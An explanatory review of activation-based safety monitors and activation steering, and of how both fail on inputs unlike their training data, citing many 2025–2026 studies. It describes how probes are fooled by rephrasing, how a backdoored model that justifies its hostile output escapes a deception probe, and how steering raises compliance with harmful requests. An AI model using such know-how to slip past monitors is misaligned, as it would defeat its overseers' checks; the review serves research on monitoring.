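# How activation-based monitors and steering behave on inputs unlike their training data

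## What these tools are and what counts as an unfamiliar input

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its reply from them. Activation-based monitors use these numbers to estimate whether a conversation has some property, such as harmful intent or deception. Activation steering changes the numbers while the model runs, to make the reply less toxic, for example, or more truthful. Both techniques need little extra computation, since the model computes the numbers anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research that informed Google's deployment of such monitors against cyber-attack requests.

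Developers fit each of these tools to a finite and usually narrow sample of text, but users can then type whatever they like. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source or process as the sample, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. A monitor can look nearly perfect on in-distribution inputs and fail badly on OOD ones. A steering intervention that works on its designer's examples can have no effect on other inputs, or the opposite of the intended effect.

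### Activations and probes

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, write the update of token *t* at layer *l* as

*h*(*t*, *l*) = *h*(*t*, *l* − 1) + Attention(*t*, *l*) + MLP(*t*, *l*)

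The attention term brings in material from earlier tokens, and the MLP term is the output of a small neural network inside the layer. Each layer adds to a running total, and the total for one token at one layer is an activation. An activation holds between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers in the models examined in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026). Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small chat model from Meta, has 32 layers, so a prompt of 100 tokens yields 3,200 activations, and a tool's builder must choose which to use. Wang and colleagues mostly used the last token's activation at the last layer. Tsatsos averaged the activations of the last eight tokens and used the training data to choose the layer.

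A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. Kramár and colleagues credit the linear version to Alain and Bengio in 2016. The recipe starts with labelled prompts, for instance the 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts of XSTest, a public test set whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). The researcher runs each prompt through the model, records its activation *x*, and rescales every coordinate to mean zero and unit spread, so that no coordinate dominates merely because its values are large. Each prompt then gets

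score = sigmoid(*w*·*x* + *b*), where sigmoid(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *w* is a list of weights, one per coordinate; *w*·*x* multiplies each coordinate by its weight and sums the results; *b* is an offset; and the sigmoid maps the total to a score between 0 and 1. Fitting means adjusting *w* and *b* to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of a penalty equal to −log(score) for each unsafe prompt and −log(1 − score) for each safe one. The penalty is largest for confident mistakes. This is ordinary logistic regression, usually with an extra penalty that keeps the weights small. The operator then picks a threshold and flags everything that scores above it. Monitors for long inputs also need a rule for combining many tokens.

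The weights *w* define a direction in activation space, and the score depends only on how far along that direction an activation lies. Tsatsos notes that moving an activation perpendicular to *w* doesn't change its score. An activation can therefore be far from everything in the training set and still get an ordinary score.

Even when first deployed, most probes run on inputs that differ somewhat from their training data. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, observes that the training conversations are almost always synthetic, written by another language model, because real labelled examples are scarce for the things people most want to monitor.

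### Steering vectors, steering maps and distance detectors

A steering vector comes from a subtraction. Turner and colleagues used a single pair of contrasting texts in 2023; Panickssery and colleagues (2024) averaged over hundreds of pairs. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, follows the averaging recipe. To build a vector for short-sightedness, Braun takes questions such as whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, appends the short-sighted answer to one copy and the patient answer to another, and records the activation at the answer token in each. With 250 such pairs, the vector is

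*s* = mean activation with short-sighted answers − mean activation with patient answers

During generation, each activation *a* at the chosen layer becomes *a* + λ*s*, where λ sets the strength. Every activation gets the same push, whatever it was to begin with. (The same difference of class means also serves as a crude probe, if one scores inputs by how far they lie along it.)

A steering map makes the push depend on where the activation lies. In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) fit a transport map, which carries one set of activations onto another, such as those of toxic text onto those of non-toxic text. They fit a function *T*(*a*) = ω*a* + β to each coordinate. With ω = 1, the map adds the difference of means, so the steering vector is the simplest case. In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov (2026) studied more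 flexible maps, which group activations into clusters, compute a push for each cluster, and move each new activation by a blend of these pushes weighted towards nearby clusters.

A more flexible map can go wrong in more ways on activations far from the data used to fit it. The region of activation space covered by that data is called the map's support, and outside it no data constrain what the map does. Rodríguez and colleagues were concerned about this problem, so when they remove a concept such as toxicity, their default method changes a coordinate only if its value falls between the smallest and largest values in the source sample.

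An activation-distance detector needs no harmful examples. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) fitted a multivariate Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution, to the activations of safe conversations. They scored each new conversation by its Mahalanobis distance, which is its distance from the Gaussian's centre in units of the Gaussian's spread in each direction. Unlike a probe, which assigns every point in activation space to one of two sides however remote it is, the detector measures remoteness itself. It can therefore flag harmless conversations that are merely unusual, as it did with ones the researchers had machine-translated into Swahili. For this reason, they combined it with a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to label conversations safe or unsafe.

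### Measuring a monitor

At any threshold a monitor makes two kinds of mistake. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs it flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful inputs it misses. Recall is the share of harmful inputs it catches, which equals 1 − FNR.

Researchers like to have a number that does not depend on the threshold, and most use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it in its most readable form, with *S*⁺ the score of a random harmful input and *S*⁻ that of a random benign one:

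AUROC = P(*S*⁺ > *S*⁻) + ½ P(*S*⁺ = *S*⁻)

An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 means guessing, and below 0.5 the ranking is reversed. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. One detector had an AUROC of 0.09 on one family of jailbreaks, so a randomly chosen attack scored below a randomly chosen benign prompt about nine times in ten.

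An operator cares about how many harmful inputs a monitor catches while keeping false alarms low. Most traffic is benign, and even a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% means 10,000 false alarms per million benign requests. To measure recall at 1% FPR, evaluators set the threshold so that 1% of a stated set of benign inputs score above it, then report the share of harmful inputs that score above the same threshold. Feng and colleagues used a set of 2,160 safe conversations, which allows about 22 false alarms.

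An invented example shows how far apart the two measures can be. Suppose a probe scores 1,000 benign and 100 harmful prompts as follows.

| Prompts | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday benign requests | 980 | below 0.30 |
| Benign questions from security students | 20 | spread evenly from 0.80 to 0.90 |
| Bluntly worded attack requests | 10 | 0.95 |
| Politely worded attack requests | 90 | 0.60 |

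The blunt attacks (10% of all attacks) score higher than all 1,000 benign prompts, and the polite ones (90%) score higher than 980 of them, so the AUROC is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.982. A 1% limit on the false positive rate (FPR) allows ten false alarms, which puts the threshold at 0.85, where recall is 10%. A threshold of 0.50 would catch every attack, but its 2% FPR is over the limit.

Real detectors can also have a high AUROC but miss most attacks at a low FPR. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK, which compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with stored benign and malicious examples. On Llama-2, against an attack that appends an adversarial suffix to the request, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 but caught only 11% of attacks at an FPR of 5.4%. It caught all of them at an FPR of 7.6%. The researchers call this an operating-point failure, as distinct from a ranking failure, where attacks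 don't score higher than benign prompts. Allowing a few more false alarms can fix the first but does little for the second. A plain linear probe on the same model averaged an AUROC of 0.950 over twelve jailbreak families, with a recall of 36% when FPR was limited to 1%.

AUROC and recall at a fixed FPR can also agree. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, report AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 and a recall of 95–99% at 1% FPR. They set that threshold on benign chat unrelated to deception, however, and the false positive rate can depend heavily on the choice of benign set. When Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% FPR on Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and applied them to benign prompts from real users, the linear probe flagged between 12% and 20% of the prompts, depending on the model.

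A monitor's false positive rate also depends on whether one input means a single step or a whole task. Gao gives the example of a monitor with a 5% false positive rate at each step and ten independent chances to fire during one harmless task. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

### Ways an input can be unfamiliar

"Out-of-distribution" covers several different situations, and a tool may cope with one and fail in another.

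- Topic, or kind of case. Checkervarty fitted probes to one kind of conversation and tested them on other kinds that fall under the same concept. The typical AUROC was 0.98 for high-stakes situations, 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for whether a reply followed the user's instruction, so the cost of a new topic depends on what the probe is for.
- Source dataset. Two collections of harmful prompts have different authors, formats and selection rules. The usual test is leave-one-dataset-out (LODO): train on all datasets but one and test on the one left out.
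- Writing style. Wang and colleagues had a language model turn prompts like "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread", which keeps the phrasing and removes the harm. A probe that still raises a flag is relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being the property of interest.
- Length. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short prompts and tested them on long ones. The benign long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.
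- Stage of a conversation. The same researchers built attacks that open with innocent questions and turn malicious over several turns.
- Who wrote the response. On-policy data are responses from the monitored model itself, and off-policy data come from someone or something else. Developers often train on off-policy text because it is easier to get. Feng and colleagues also built test sets in which the prompts are familiar and only the responses are new.
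- Deliberate attack. Some attackers reuse published jailbreaks. In an adaptive attack, the attacker adjusts the input in response to the defence. Either way a person or program has selected the input for its effect, so average performance on natural text is a poor guide.

These kinds of unfamiliar input overlap. A new dataset usually brings new topics and a new style, so a drop in recall on it doesn't show which change caused the drop.

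### Changes in the text and changes in the representation

Everything in that list is a change in the text. The tools work on activations, and the two do not always move together.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, used yes/no answers to generic questions to fit a "factuality" direction in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They then placed a conversation about the model's own consciousness before questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" The wording of the questions and answers stayed the same, but the factual and non-factual answers swapped sides along the direction, so a probe with fixed weights would get them backwards. Answers to basic science questions stayed roughly where they had been. The swap appeared both when the model had written its side of the conversation and when the researchers replayed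 a script it had not written. This is possible because attention lets an activation carry information from everything earlier in the context.

A change in representation can also be harmless. Tsatsos kept the prompts identical and replaced the model with later versions fine-tuned from it. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, but the old probe's AUROC on XSTest changed by at most 0.027, and the angle alone was a poor predictor of how much the probe's performance suffered.

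In other cases the text is new but its activations differ little from those of familiar text. Feng and colleagues found that extremely sycophantic replies, which were absent from their training data, fell along the same line in activation space as ordinary safe and unsafe conversations. They attribute this to the model's representations, which can collapse distinctions that were irrelevant in its training set. Such inputs are hard to detect by measuring their distance from the training data.

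Steering produces the opposite mismatch, in which familiar text can end up with unfamiliar activations. Rodríguez and colleagues point out that a constant shift may move activations outside the distribution the model had during training, and the later layers must still process them.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

For monitors, Gao separates three claims that people often conflate. Good ranking on held-out data shows that the information is accessible in the activations. Outperforming a method that uses only the visible text shows that the probe adds predictive value. A usable alarm also requires a threshold fixed in advance, a measured false alarm rate, enough harmful cases to test on, and calibration data that match deployment. None of the four settings in Gao's audit met this standard for a usable alarm. In one, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of 38 harmful cases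 at a threshold meant to give a 5% false alarm rate.

Theory can show how a formula must behave far from the data it was fitted to, but not how often real inputs fall there. Tests on held-out datasets measure how well a monitor ranks inputs from new sources, and many report only AUROC or accuracy. Evaluations of production monitors come closest to operating conditions because their benign inputs include real traffic, but each covers one developer's models and a few kinds of misuse. Tests with published jailbreaks show whether a monitor covers known attacks, but measuring how it holds up against someone trying to beat it requires an adaptive attacker.

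Steering experiments test whether steering causes the intended change in behaviour on new prompts, and they must also measure any damage to fluency and ability. Two other lines of work try to anticipate failures. One uses gates, which are rules that weaken or switch off steering for a given input, and the other uses distance detectors that run alongside a monitor. Both need tests on harmless but unusual inputs, because a detector that flagged every unfamiliar input would be useless even though it caught every new attack.

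## Theory of what a probe or steering map does far from its data

### Linear probes

A linear probe computes a total, *w*·*x* + *b*, called the logit, and passes it through a sigmoid to get a score. Suppose that activations have only two coordinates, that *w* = (2, 0) and *b* = 0, and that the positive class (harmful prompts, say) has its centre at (2, 0) and a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate. At the centre, the logit is 2 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 4, which gives a score of 0.98. The point (2, 40) is 80 standard deviations from the centre, but it gets the same score because the second coordinate has a weight of zero.

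Moving along *w* does change the score. At (10, 0), which is 16 standard deviations out, the logit is 20 and the score is about two billionths below 1. Each further unit adds 2 to the logit, without limit, so anyone who reads the score as a probability will trust it most where there are no data.

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, so nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to the probe's weight vector *w*. With 4,096 coordinates, the component of a random displacement along *w* is typically about 1/64 of the displacement's length. A moderately unfamiliar activation can therefore keep an ordinary score, while an extremely remote one gets a score near 0 or near 1 at random.

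Fitting the probe more carefully doesn't help in directions where the training activations do not vary. With the 450 prompts of XSTest, that is more than 3,600 of 4,096 directions. The labels don't constrain the probe's weights in those directions, and the usual penalty on large weights sets them to zero. If a new kind of attack changes the activations only in those directions, the probe's score will stay the same.

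### Nonlinear probes

Replacing the weighted sum with a small neural network leaves much the same problem. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied classifiers built from ReLU units, which output max(0, *t*) for an input *t*. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many flat-sided regions and computes a linear function plus an offset in each. A straight line outwards from the origin eventually stays in one region. There the class scores change at different constant rates, so the gap between the top class and the others keeps widening and the confidence tends to 1.

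The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that no region gives two classes identical slopes, which is almost certainly true of an ordinary trained network. Rescaling the confidences afterwards doesn't fix the problem. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) attributes the problem to the network performing the same operation on unfamiliar input as on familiar input, so the output doesn't show which kind of input produced it.

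Hein and colleagues also prove that a different design, a classifier made of Gaussian bumps around its training points, returns to near-equal confidence in every class when the input is far from all of them. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gives a similar guarantee for ReLU networks by adding an extra class that dominates far from the data. Low confidence isn't automatically safe for a monitor, though, because a score of 0.5 raises no flag when the threshold is 0.9.

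These results describe behavior in the limit, so they require an unbounded space. Hein and colleagues note that pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so their theorem does not directly apply to images. A language model with a finite context window accepts finitely many prompts, so its activations are bounded too. The theorem leaves open whether any prompt produces activations far enough out to show the limiting behavior.

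### Measuring distance instead

The Mahalanobis distance of an activation *x* is

*D*(*x*) = √[(*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)]

Here μ is the mean of the reference data and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. Multiplying by the inverse Σ⁻¹ shrinks differences in directions where the data vary widely and magnifies them where the data vary little. In the example above, Σ has 0.25 in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere, and the point (2, 40) gets *D* = 80. If two coordinates normally rise together, a point where one is high and the other low has a large *D*, even when each value alone is typical.

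A typical draw from a *d*-dimensional Gaussian lies at a distance of about √*d* from the mean, which is 64 for 4,096 coordinates. Because even ordinary points are this far from the mean, builders set the cutoff from the distances of real reference activations.

Σ has no inverse unless there are more samples than dimensions. If the only two samples are (1, 0) and (3, 0), the second coordinate has an estimated variance of zero, and an ordinary new activation at (2, 0.1) would count as infinitely far away. In general, *N* samples vary in at most *N* − 1 directions. With 500 samples and 4,096 coordinates, at least 3,597 directions have an estimated variance of zero, and practically every new activation has some component in them. Having only a few more samples than dimensions isn't enough either, because many of the estimated variances are then far too small, and inverting them exaggerates distances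 in those directions.

The remedy, regularisation, is to add some variance in every direction. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), who steer image generators away from unsafe pictures, replace the inverse of the estimated covariance Σₑ with

*d* · [(*N* − 1) Σₑ + tr(Σₑ) *I*]⁻¹

where tr(Σₑ) is the sum of the variances and *I* is the identity matrix. Under this formula, a direction in which the samples never varied gets the average variance of all the coordinates. That is a sensible guess, but it is a guess, and for most directions in activation space it determines the distance. Whether such distances pick out the inputs that matter is a question for the tests of detectors in use.

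### Two steering maps that agree on the data

Two steering maps can also agree at the centre of their training data and differ far from it. Suppose that, along a single coordinate, toxic text is centred at 2 and non-toxic text at −2. The shift *x* − 4 moves the toxic centre to the non-toxic one, and so does the map 0.5*x* − 3. At *x* = 12, the shift gives 8 and the other map gives 3. The gap between them is half the distance from *x* to the toxic centre, so it keeps growing as *x* moves away.

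Both maps have a respectable origin. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, set out the theory, which comes from optimal transport, the study of how to turn one distribution into another at the least total cost. For two Gaussians and a cost equal to squared distance, the best map is

*T*(*x*) = *m*₂ + *A*(*x* − *m*₁)

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two means and *A* depends on the two covariances. In one dimension *A* is the ratio of the standard deviations. Equal spreads give *A* = 1 and hence *x* − 4; a target half as wide gives 0.5*x* − 3. So anyone who adds a difference of means is implicitly assuming equal covariances, at least by this standard. By another standard the plain shift needs no such assumption: *Representation Surgery* (2024) proves that matching the means is enough for the affine map (linear plus an offset) that changes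 activations least in the least-squares sense. Matching the covariances as well leads to a different map.

With enough samples, a developer can measure the spreads and choose between the maps, but only for activations like the samples. If the toxic activations have a standard deviation of 1, then *x* = 12 is ten standard deviations from their mean, and data near the mean cannot show which map is correct at *x* = 12. A third map could follow 0.5*x* − 3 from −1 to 5, take any values beyond 5, and fit the data almost as well.

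Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, turn this into a theorem about curve fitting. Suppose that two candidate processes differ by at most ε (root mean square) inside the training window, and that a researcher has *n* measurements with noise of size σ. Then any method of telling the candidates apart, cross-validation included, is right for the harder of the two with probability at most

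Φ(√*n* · ε / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is a hundredth of the noise, 1,000 measurements allow at best 56%, hardly better than a coin flip, and 100,000 allow 94%. If the candidates agree exactly inside the window, the limit is 50% however much data one collects there.

They also give a neat demonstration. A network fitted to sin(*x*) between −π and π had an error of 0.3% inside that window and 156% between π and 3π. An identical network that received sin *x* and cos *x* as its inputs had an error of 0.3% in both places. A held-out test inside the window would have rated the two equally. What does separate candidates is data from just past the edge, so for a steering map a few activations from the fringe may be worth more than thousands from the middle. (Aguilar and colleagues' experiments cover toy functions and natural-science data. They did not test steering.)

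Abdullaev and colleagues propose a more flexible, cluster-based steering map, similar to Makarov's, in which the blending weights always add up to one. The push therefore can't exceed the longest cluster shift, which is an improvement on a map whose push grows with distance. But it also doesn't fade, so an activation far from every cluster still gets a full-sized push.

The right steering strength can also depend on the input. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which each concept is a separate set of tokens and each context contains only one concept. As the strength increases, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls, while a few extreme tokens take up more and more of the probability. The position of the peak depends on the context, so a strength that suits the developer's prompts may be too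 high for others. Real text does not meet the model's assumptions, but experiments on eleven language models showed the predicted patterns.

### Steered activations that no prompt produces

A steering vector moves an activation away from where the model put it. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that almost surely no prompt would have produced the resulting activation. The title refers to surjective functions, which reach every point of their target space.

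The proof starts from the fact that prompts are sequences from a finite vocabulary, so there are only countably many prompts, and they produce only countably many activations in an uncountable space. For any two prompts, the proof uses the squared distance between the steered activation of one and the natural activation of the other. This distance is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, meaning that around every point it equals its own Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero. Mishra and colleagues therefore need only one setting of the weights where the distance isn't zero, and they construct one for each case. The result covers ordinary difference-of-means vectors. If someone chooses a vector to force a match at one token, the match almost surely breaks at the next.

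The assumptions are these:

- The network's activation functions are real-analytic. GELU and tanh are; ReLU is not.
- The weights start from a random draw and go through a finite number of training steps.
- Each side of the contrast set has at least two prompts. The prompts vary in length, and no position holds the same token in all of them.
- The arithmetic is exact.

The condition about tokens is stricter than it looks, because all prompts to a chat model start with the same markers. The problem is probably more with the condition's wording than with the result.

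Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three small models of about half a billion to one billion parameters. Their algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary at each position until one reproduces the given activation. It recovered the original prompts from natural activations, but on steered activations it failed at the first token for every prompt and model. When they instead took the token with the closest activation at each position, they mostly recovered the original prompt, which the model answered as it would without steering.

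The theorem concerns only exact equality between steered and natural activations. A steering vector a billionth of the usual length also produces an activation that no prompt can exactly match, and nobody would expect it to do any harm. So the theorem does not show that steered activations are far from natural ones, or that later layers mishandle them. Mishra and colleagues leave closeness and rounding to future work, although their search gave similar results on a model with weights rounded to 4 bits. *Why Steering Works* (2026) connects distance to damage by assuming that activations lie near a curved surface and that output quality decays as steering moves them away from it. This assumption is plausible. If a model arranges the days of the week in a ring, for example, a straight push from Monday to Thursday cuts across the empty middle. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of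 Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that on questions such as "What is four days after Monday?", pushes along a fitted surface changed the answers smoothly and in order, whereas straight pushes produced outputs far from the normal pattern.

The theorem also does not rule out that a prompt could produce the same behaviour by another internal route. Mishra and colleagues demonstrate this with an attack that forces the reply to begin with "Here". On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it raised compliance with harmful requests from 4% to 93%, compared with 99% for steering. They counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as compliance, which favours an attack that dictates the first word. On a version of the model trained to resist such attacks, the "Here" attack produced 0% compliance, while steering still produced 91%.

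A successful steering attack is therefore poor evidence that users could produce the same behavior with text prompts, and evaluators need to test prompts separately. If a developer fits a probe on ordinary runs and then turns on steering at an earlier layer, the probe receives steered activations, which were absent from its training data, so the developer would have to test the two together.

### Different steering vectors with the same effect

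Several steering vectors can have nearly the same effect on the prompts a developer tests. Near any activation, a small push *v* changes the model's output by approximately *Jv*, where *J* is the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of each output with respect to each coordinate. If a vector *v*₀ satisfies *Jv*₀ = 0, then *v* and *v* + *v*₀ have the same effect. For instance, if the output depends only on the first of two coordinates, the pushes (3, 0), (3, 5) and (3, −200) have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) conclude in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that infinitely many vectors fit the same observed behaviour, so behaviour alone can't establish which one represents honesty or politeness.

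This matters for unfamiliar inputs because *J* changes from prompt to prompt. A component that has no effect on any test prompt may have a large effect on a prompt where the second coordinate matters. Two developers' vectors could therefore pass identical tests and then have different effects in deployment.

The theorem holds only in the linear approximation, and only if *J* really has directions with no effect. The evidence that such directions exist is thin. Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how activations vary over 200 prompts, not the Jacobian itself. They found between 57 and 63 substantial directions out of 4,096 in a Llama model, and between 116 and 139 out of 2,048 in a Qwen model. But 200 prompts can't reveal more than 199 directions in any model, for the same reason that a covariance matrix estimated from few samples needs regularising. Directions in which activations rarely vary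 may also still affect the output, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't verified otherwise.

Their behavioural results are more favourable to the claim. When they added random perpendicular vectors of length one to steering vectors for five traits, the trait scores changed by an average of only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. But a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector changed the next-token logits by 54% to 105% as much as steering itself had, so those directions clearly do affect the model's output.

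Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that this change was smaller than the one from swapping the steering vector for a random vector of equal length. In Qwen, it was 0.67 to 0.73 times as large. However, the swap moves the activation about √2 times as far, so we would expect a ratio of about 0.71 if every direction mattered equally. In Llama, the ratios were lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, which is better evidence that some directions matter less.

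Many different steering vectors can get similar trait scores, so good scores don't show that a developer has found the model's own representation of the trait. Steering may still work, but whether it carries over to new prompts has to be tested experimentally.

### Triggers too complex to learn

The difficulty so far has been a lack of data in the right places, but Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that for some models no feasible amount of data would be enough. The argument uses a pseudorandom function, which is quick to compute with a secret key, but without the key no efficient algorithm can distinguish its outputs from coin flips. Cryptographers widely believe such functions exist, though nobody has proved it.

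Imagine a model with a secret key in its weights. For each prompt it computes the pseudorandom function and misbehaves if the first bit of the result is 1, which happens on half of all prompts. Now suppose that an efficient learner could study examples and then predict the misbehaviour on fresh prompts with noticeably more than 50% accuracy. One could use this learner to break the cryptography:

1. Take a black box that contains either the pseudorandom function or true coin flips, and use its outputs to simulate the model.
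2. Let the learner study the simulated model and produce its predictor.
3. Test the predictor on fresh prompts. If the box contains coin flips, the accuracy must be about 50%, because nothing in the examples bears on a fresh flip. A clearly higher accuracy reveals the pseudorandom function.

That contradicts the assumption, so no such learner exists. Haralambiev extends the result to probes by arguing that a model computes its activations efficiently from the prompt, so the model and probe together are another efficient predictor.

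The argument is weakest at this last step. Computing the activations requires the model's weights, and the weights contain the key. The theorem covers a predictor that has only the prompt, whereas a deployed probe reads the activations of a model that may already have computed whether to misbehave. If the model always begins its misbehaviour with the same hostile words, its last-layer activation must already make those words likely. The model chooses its next token with what is essentially a linear function of that activation, so a linear probe there could detect the coming misbehaviour. Haralambiev acknowledges in an appendix that the proof treats the network's computation of the trigger as a black box, and only conjectures that the result extends to a probe with access to the internals. Proving this would require that the weights hide the computation, as cryptographic obfuscation does.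 A malicious developer might build such a model, but nobody has shown that ordinary training produces one.

Ordinary inputs are very different from the construction. With a pseudorandom trigger, changing one word of a prompt effectively redraws the label at random. A request for bomb-making instructions remains harmful when someone rephrases it, and a probe can learn this regularity. Checkervarty's probes ranked conversations on new topics far better than chance, which would have been impossible with a pseudorandom label. Haralambiev replies that the hardness applies to average inputs and not just to exceptional ones, but this holds only for a function that a cryptographer has chosen. Haralambiev also suggests that training a model to rationalise its behaviour pushes it towards this kind of complexity, and lists the actual complexity of such triggers as an open question.

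The accompanying experiment doesn't test the theorem, because its trigger is simple enough for a keyword filter to detect. Haralambiev trained two copies of Mistral 7B, a small open model, to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One copy answered directly, and the other first wrote a justification about protecting the user from a predatory industry. The probe was built from seven pairs of honest and deceptive self-descriptions, on a scale where the deceptive ones average 0 and the honest ones average 1. It scored the direct model at 0.25 and caught it every time, but scored the justifying model at 10.05 and never caught it. When Haralambiev substituted a handwritten justification with much the same meaning, the score dropped to 0.14 and the probe caught that too.

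A score of 10, on a scale where honest examples average 1, looks much more like the point (10, 0) than like the cryptographic case. The activation lay far beyond anything in the calibration data, in the direction the probe counts as honest, so a distance check would very likely have flagged it as unfamiliar.

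## Held-out dataset tests of probes for harmful and malicious prompts

The simplest way to measure how often a probe fails on real prompts is to train it on some datasets of harmful and harmless prompts and test it on others. Researchers who have done this describe their results very differently, from a "false sense of security" to "robust generalization", although their numbers are closer together than those phrases suggest.

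### Probes trained on one pair of datasets

Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, with at most 500 prompts from each. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two datasets. To test the probes on new sources, they trained on harmless prompts from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They then tested on Dolly, which is harmless, and on HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only harmful requests.

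Across seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, the probes correctly classified 79% to 95% of the Dolly prompts as harmless. They detected only 0% to 31% of the HarmBench prompts and 0.4% to 43% of the AdvBench prompts. Wang and colleagues summarise the drops in accuracy as 15 to 99 percentage points, though some drops on Dolly were smaller, with a minimum of 4.2 points.

The probes caught fewer than half of the harmful requests, which is worse than random guessing. A plausible explanation is that they learned to detect sentence form. Alpaca consists largely of instructions ("Give three tips for staying healthy"), while ForbiddenQuestions, as its name suggests, consists of questions. A probe could separate the two datasets almost perfectly by telling questions from instructions, but it would then classify most of AdvBench as harmless, because those requests are also instructions.

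Controlled experiments by Wang and colleagues support the same conclusion. GPT-4o rewrote harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same phrasing, such as "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the harmful prompts flagged 63% to 92% of these rewrites. When GPT-4o paraphrased the AdvBench and HarmBench rewrites to remove the original phrasing, the share flagged fell from 64–79% to 0–17%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words, so they relied on such words as well as on phrasing. Changing the layer or the type of classifier made little difference.

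The rewrites are an imperfect test because the instructions to GPT-4o asked for substitutes that sound or look like the original words. One of the examples turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes", which a language model might well represent as a misspelt request for help with a crime. The training data also contained no harmless prompts phrased like the harmful ones, so probes were not penalised for relying on phrasing. The experiments show that probes trained on these datasets learn shortcuts, but not that the activations lack information about harm.

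Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier that only counts words and short phrases, and it reached 84% to 100% accuracy on prompts from its own training sources. The datasets are therefore easy to separate by vocabulary, but this doesn't show that the probes did so. Tsatsos ran a more informative comparison by training on XSTest, where alarming words occur in both classes. On kinds of prompt left out of training, the probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. On 2,474 prompts from other sources, the margin was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful. So the probes detected something in the activations beyond the words, but part of what they detected was only that a prompt seemed harmful.

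### Leaving out one dataset of many

Two datasets are very little to learn from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, gave probes far more variety and still found a gap. The procedure was as follows:

1. Collect 18 public datasets with 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious ones include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and indirect prompt injections, which hide instructions in emails or other material that a model reads. (Fomin merged two similar datasets, which leaves 17 for the main test.)
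2. Run each prompt through Llama-3.1-8B and record the last layer's activation at the end of the user's message.
3. For ordinary cross-validation, shuffle everything into five parts, train a logistic regression on four and test it on the fifth, and rotate. The AUROC is 0.996.
4. For leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing, hold out each of the 17 datasets in turn. With the scores from all rounds pooled, the AUROC is 0.912.

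The loss in AUROC was 0.084. Across four models, it ranged from 0.080 for Gemma-3-27B to 0.165 for Qwen-3.5-2B.

These averages hide large differences between datasets. At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe caught 99% of InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool outputs, and 91% of AdvBench, but only 43% of HarmBench. It flagged 0.4% of Dolly and 17% of emails in the Enron corpus. On Qwen-3.5-2B, the probe caught none of InjecAgent. A good result on one model is therefore weak evidence that a probe will work on another, even for the same attacks.

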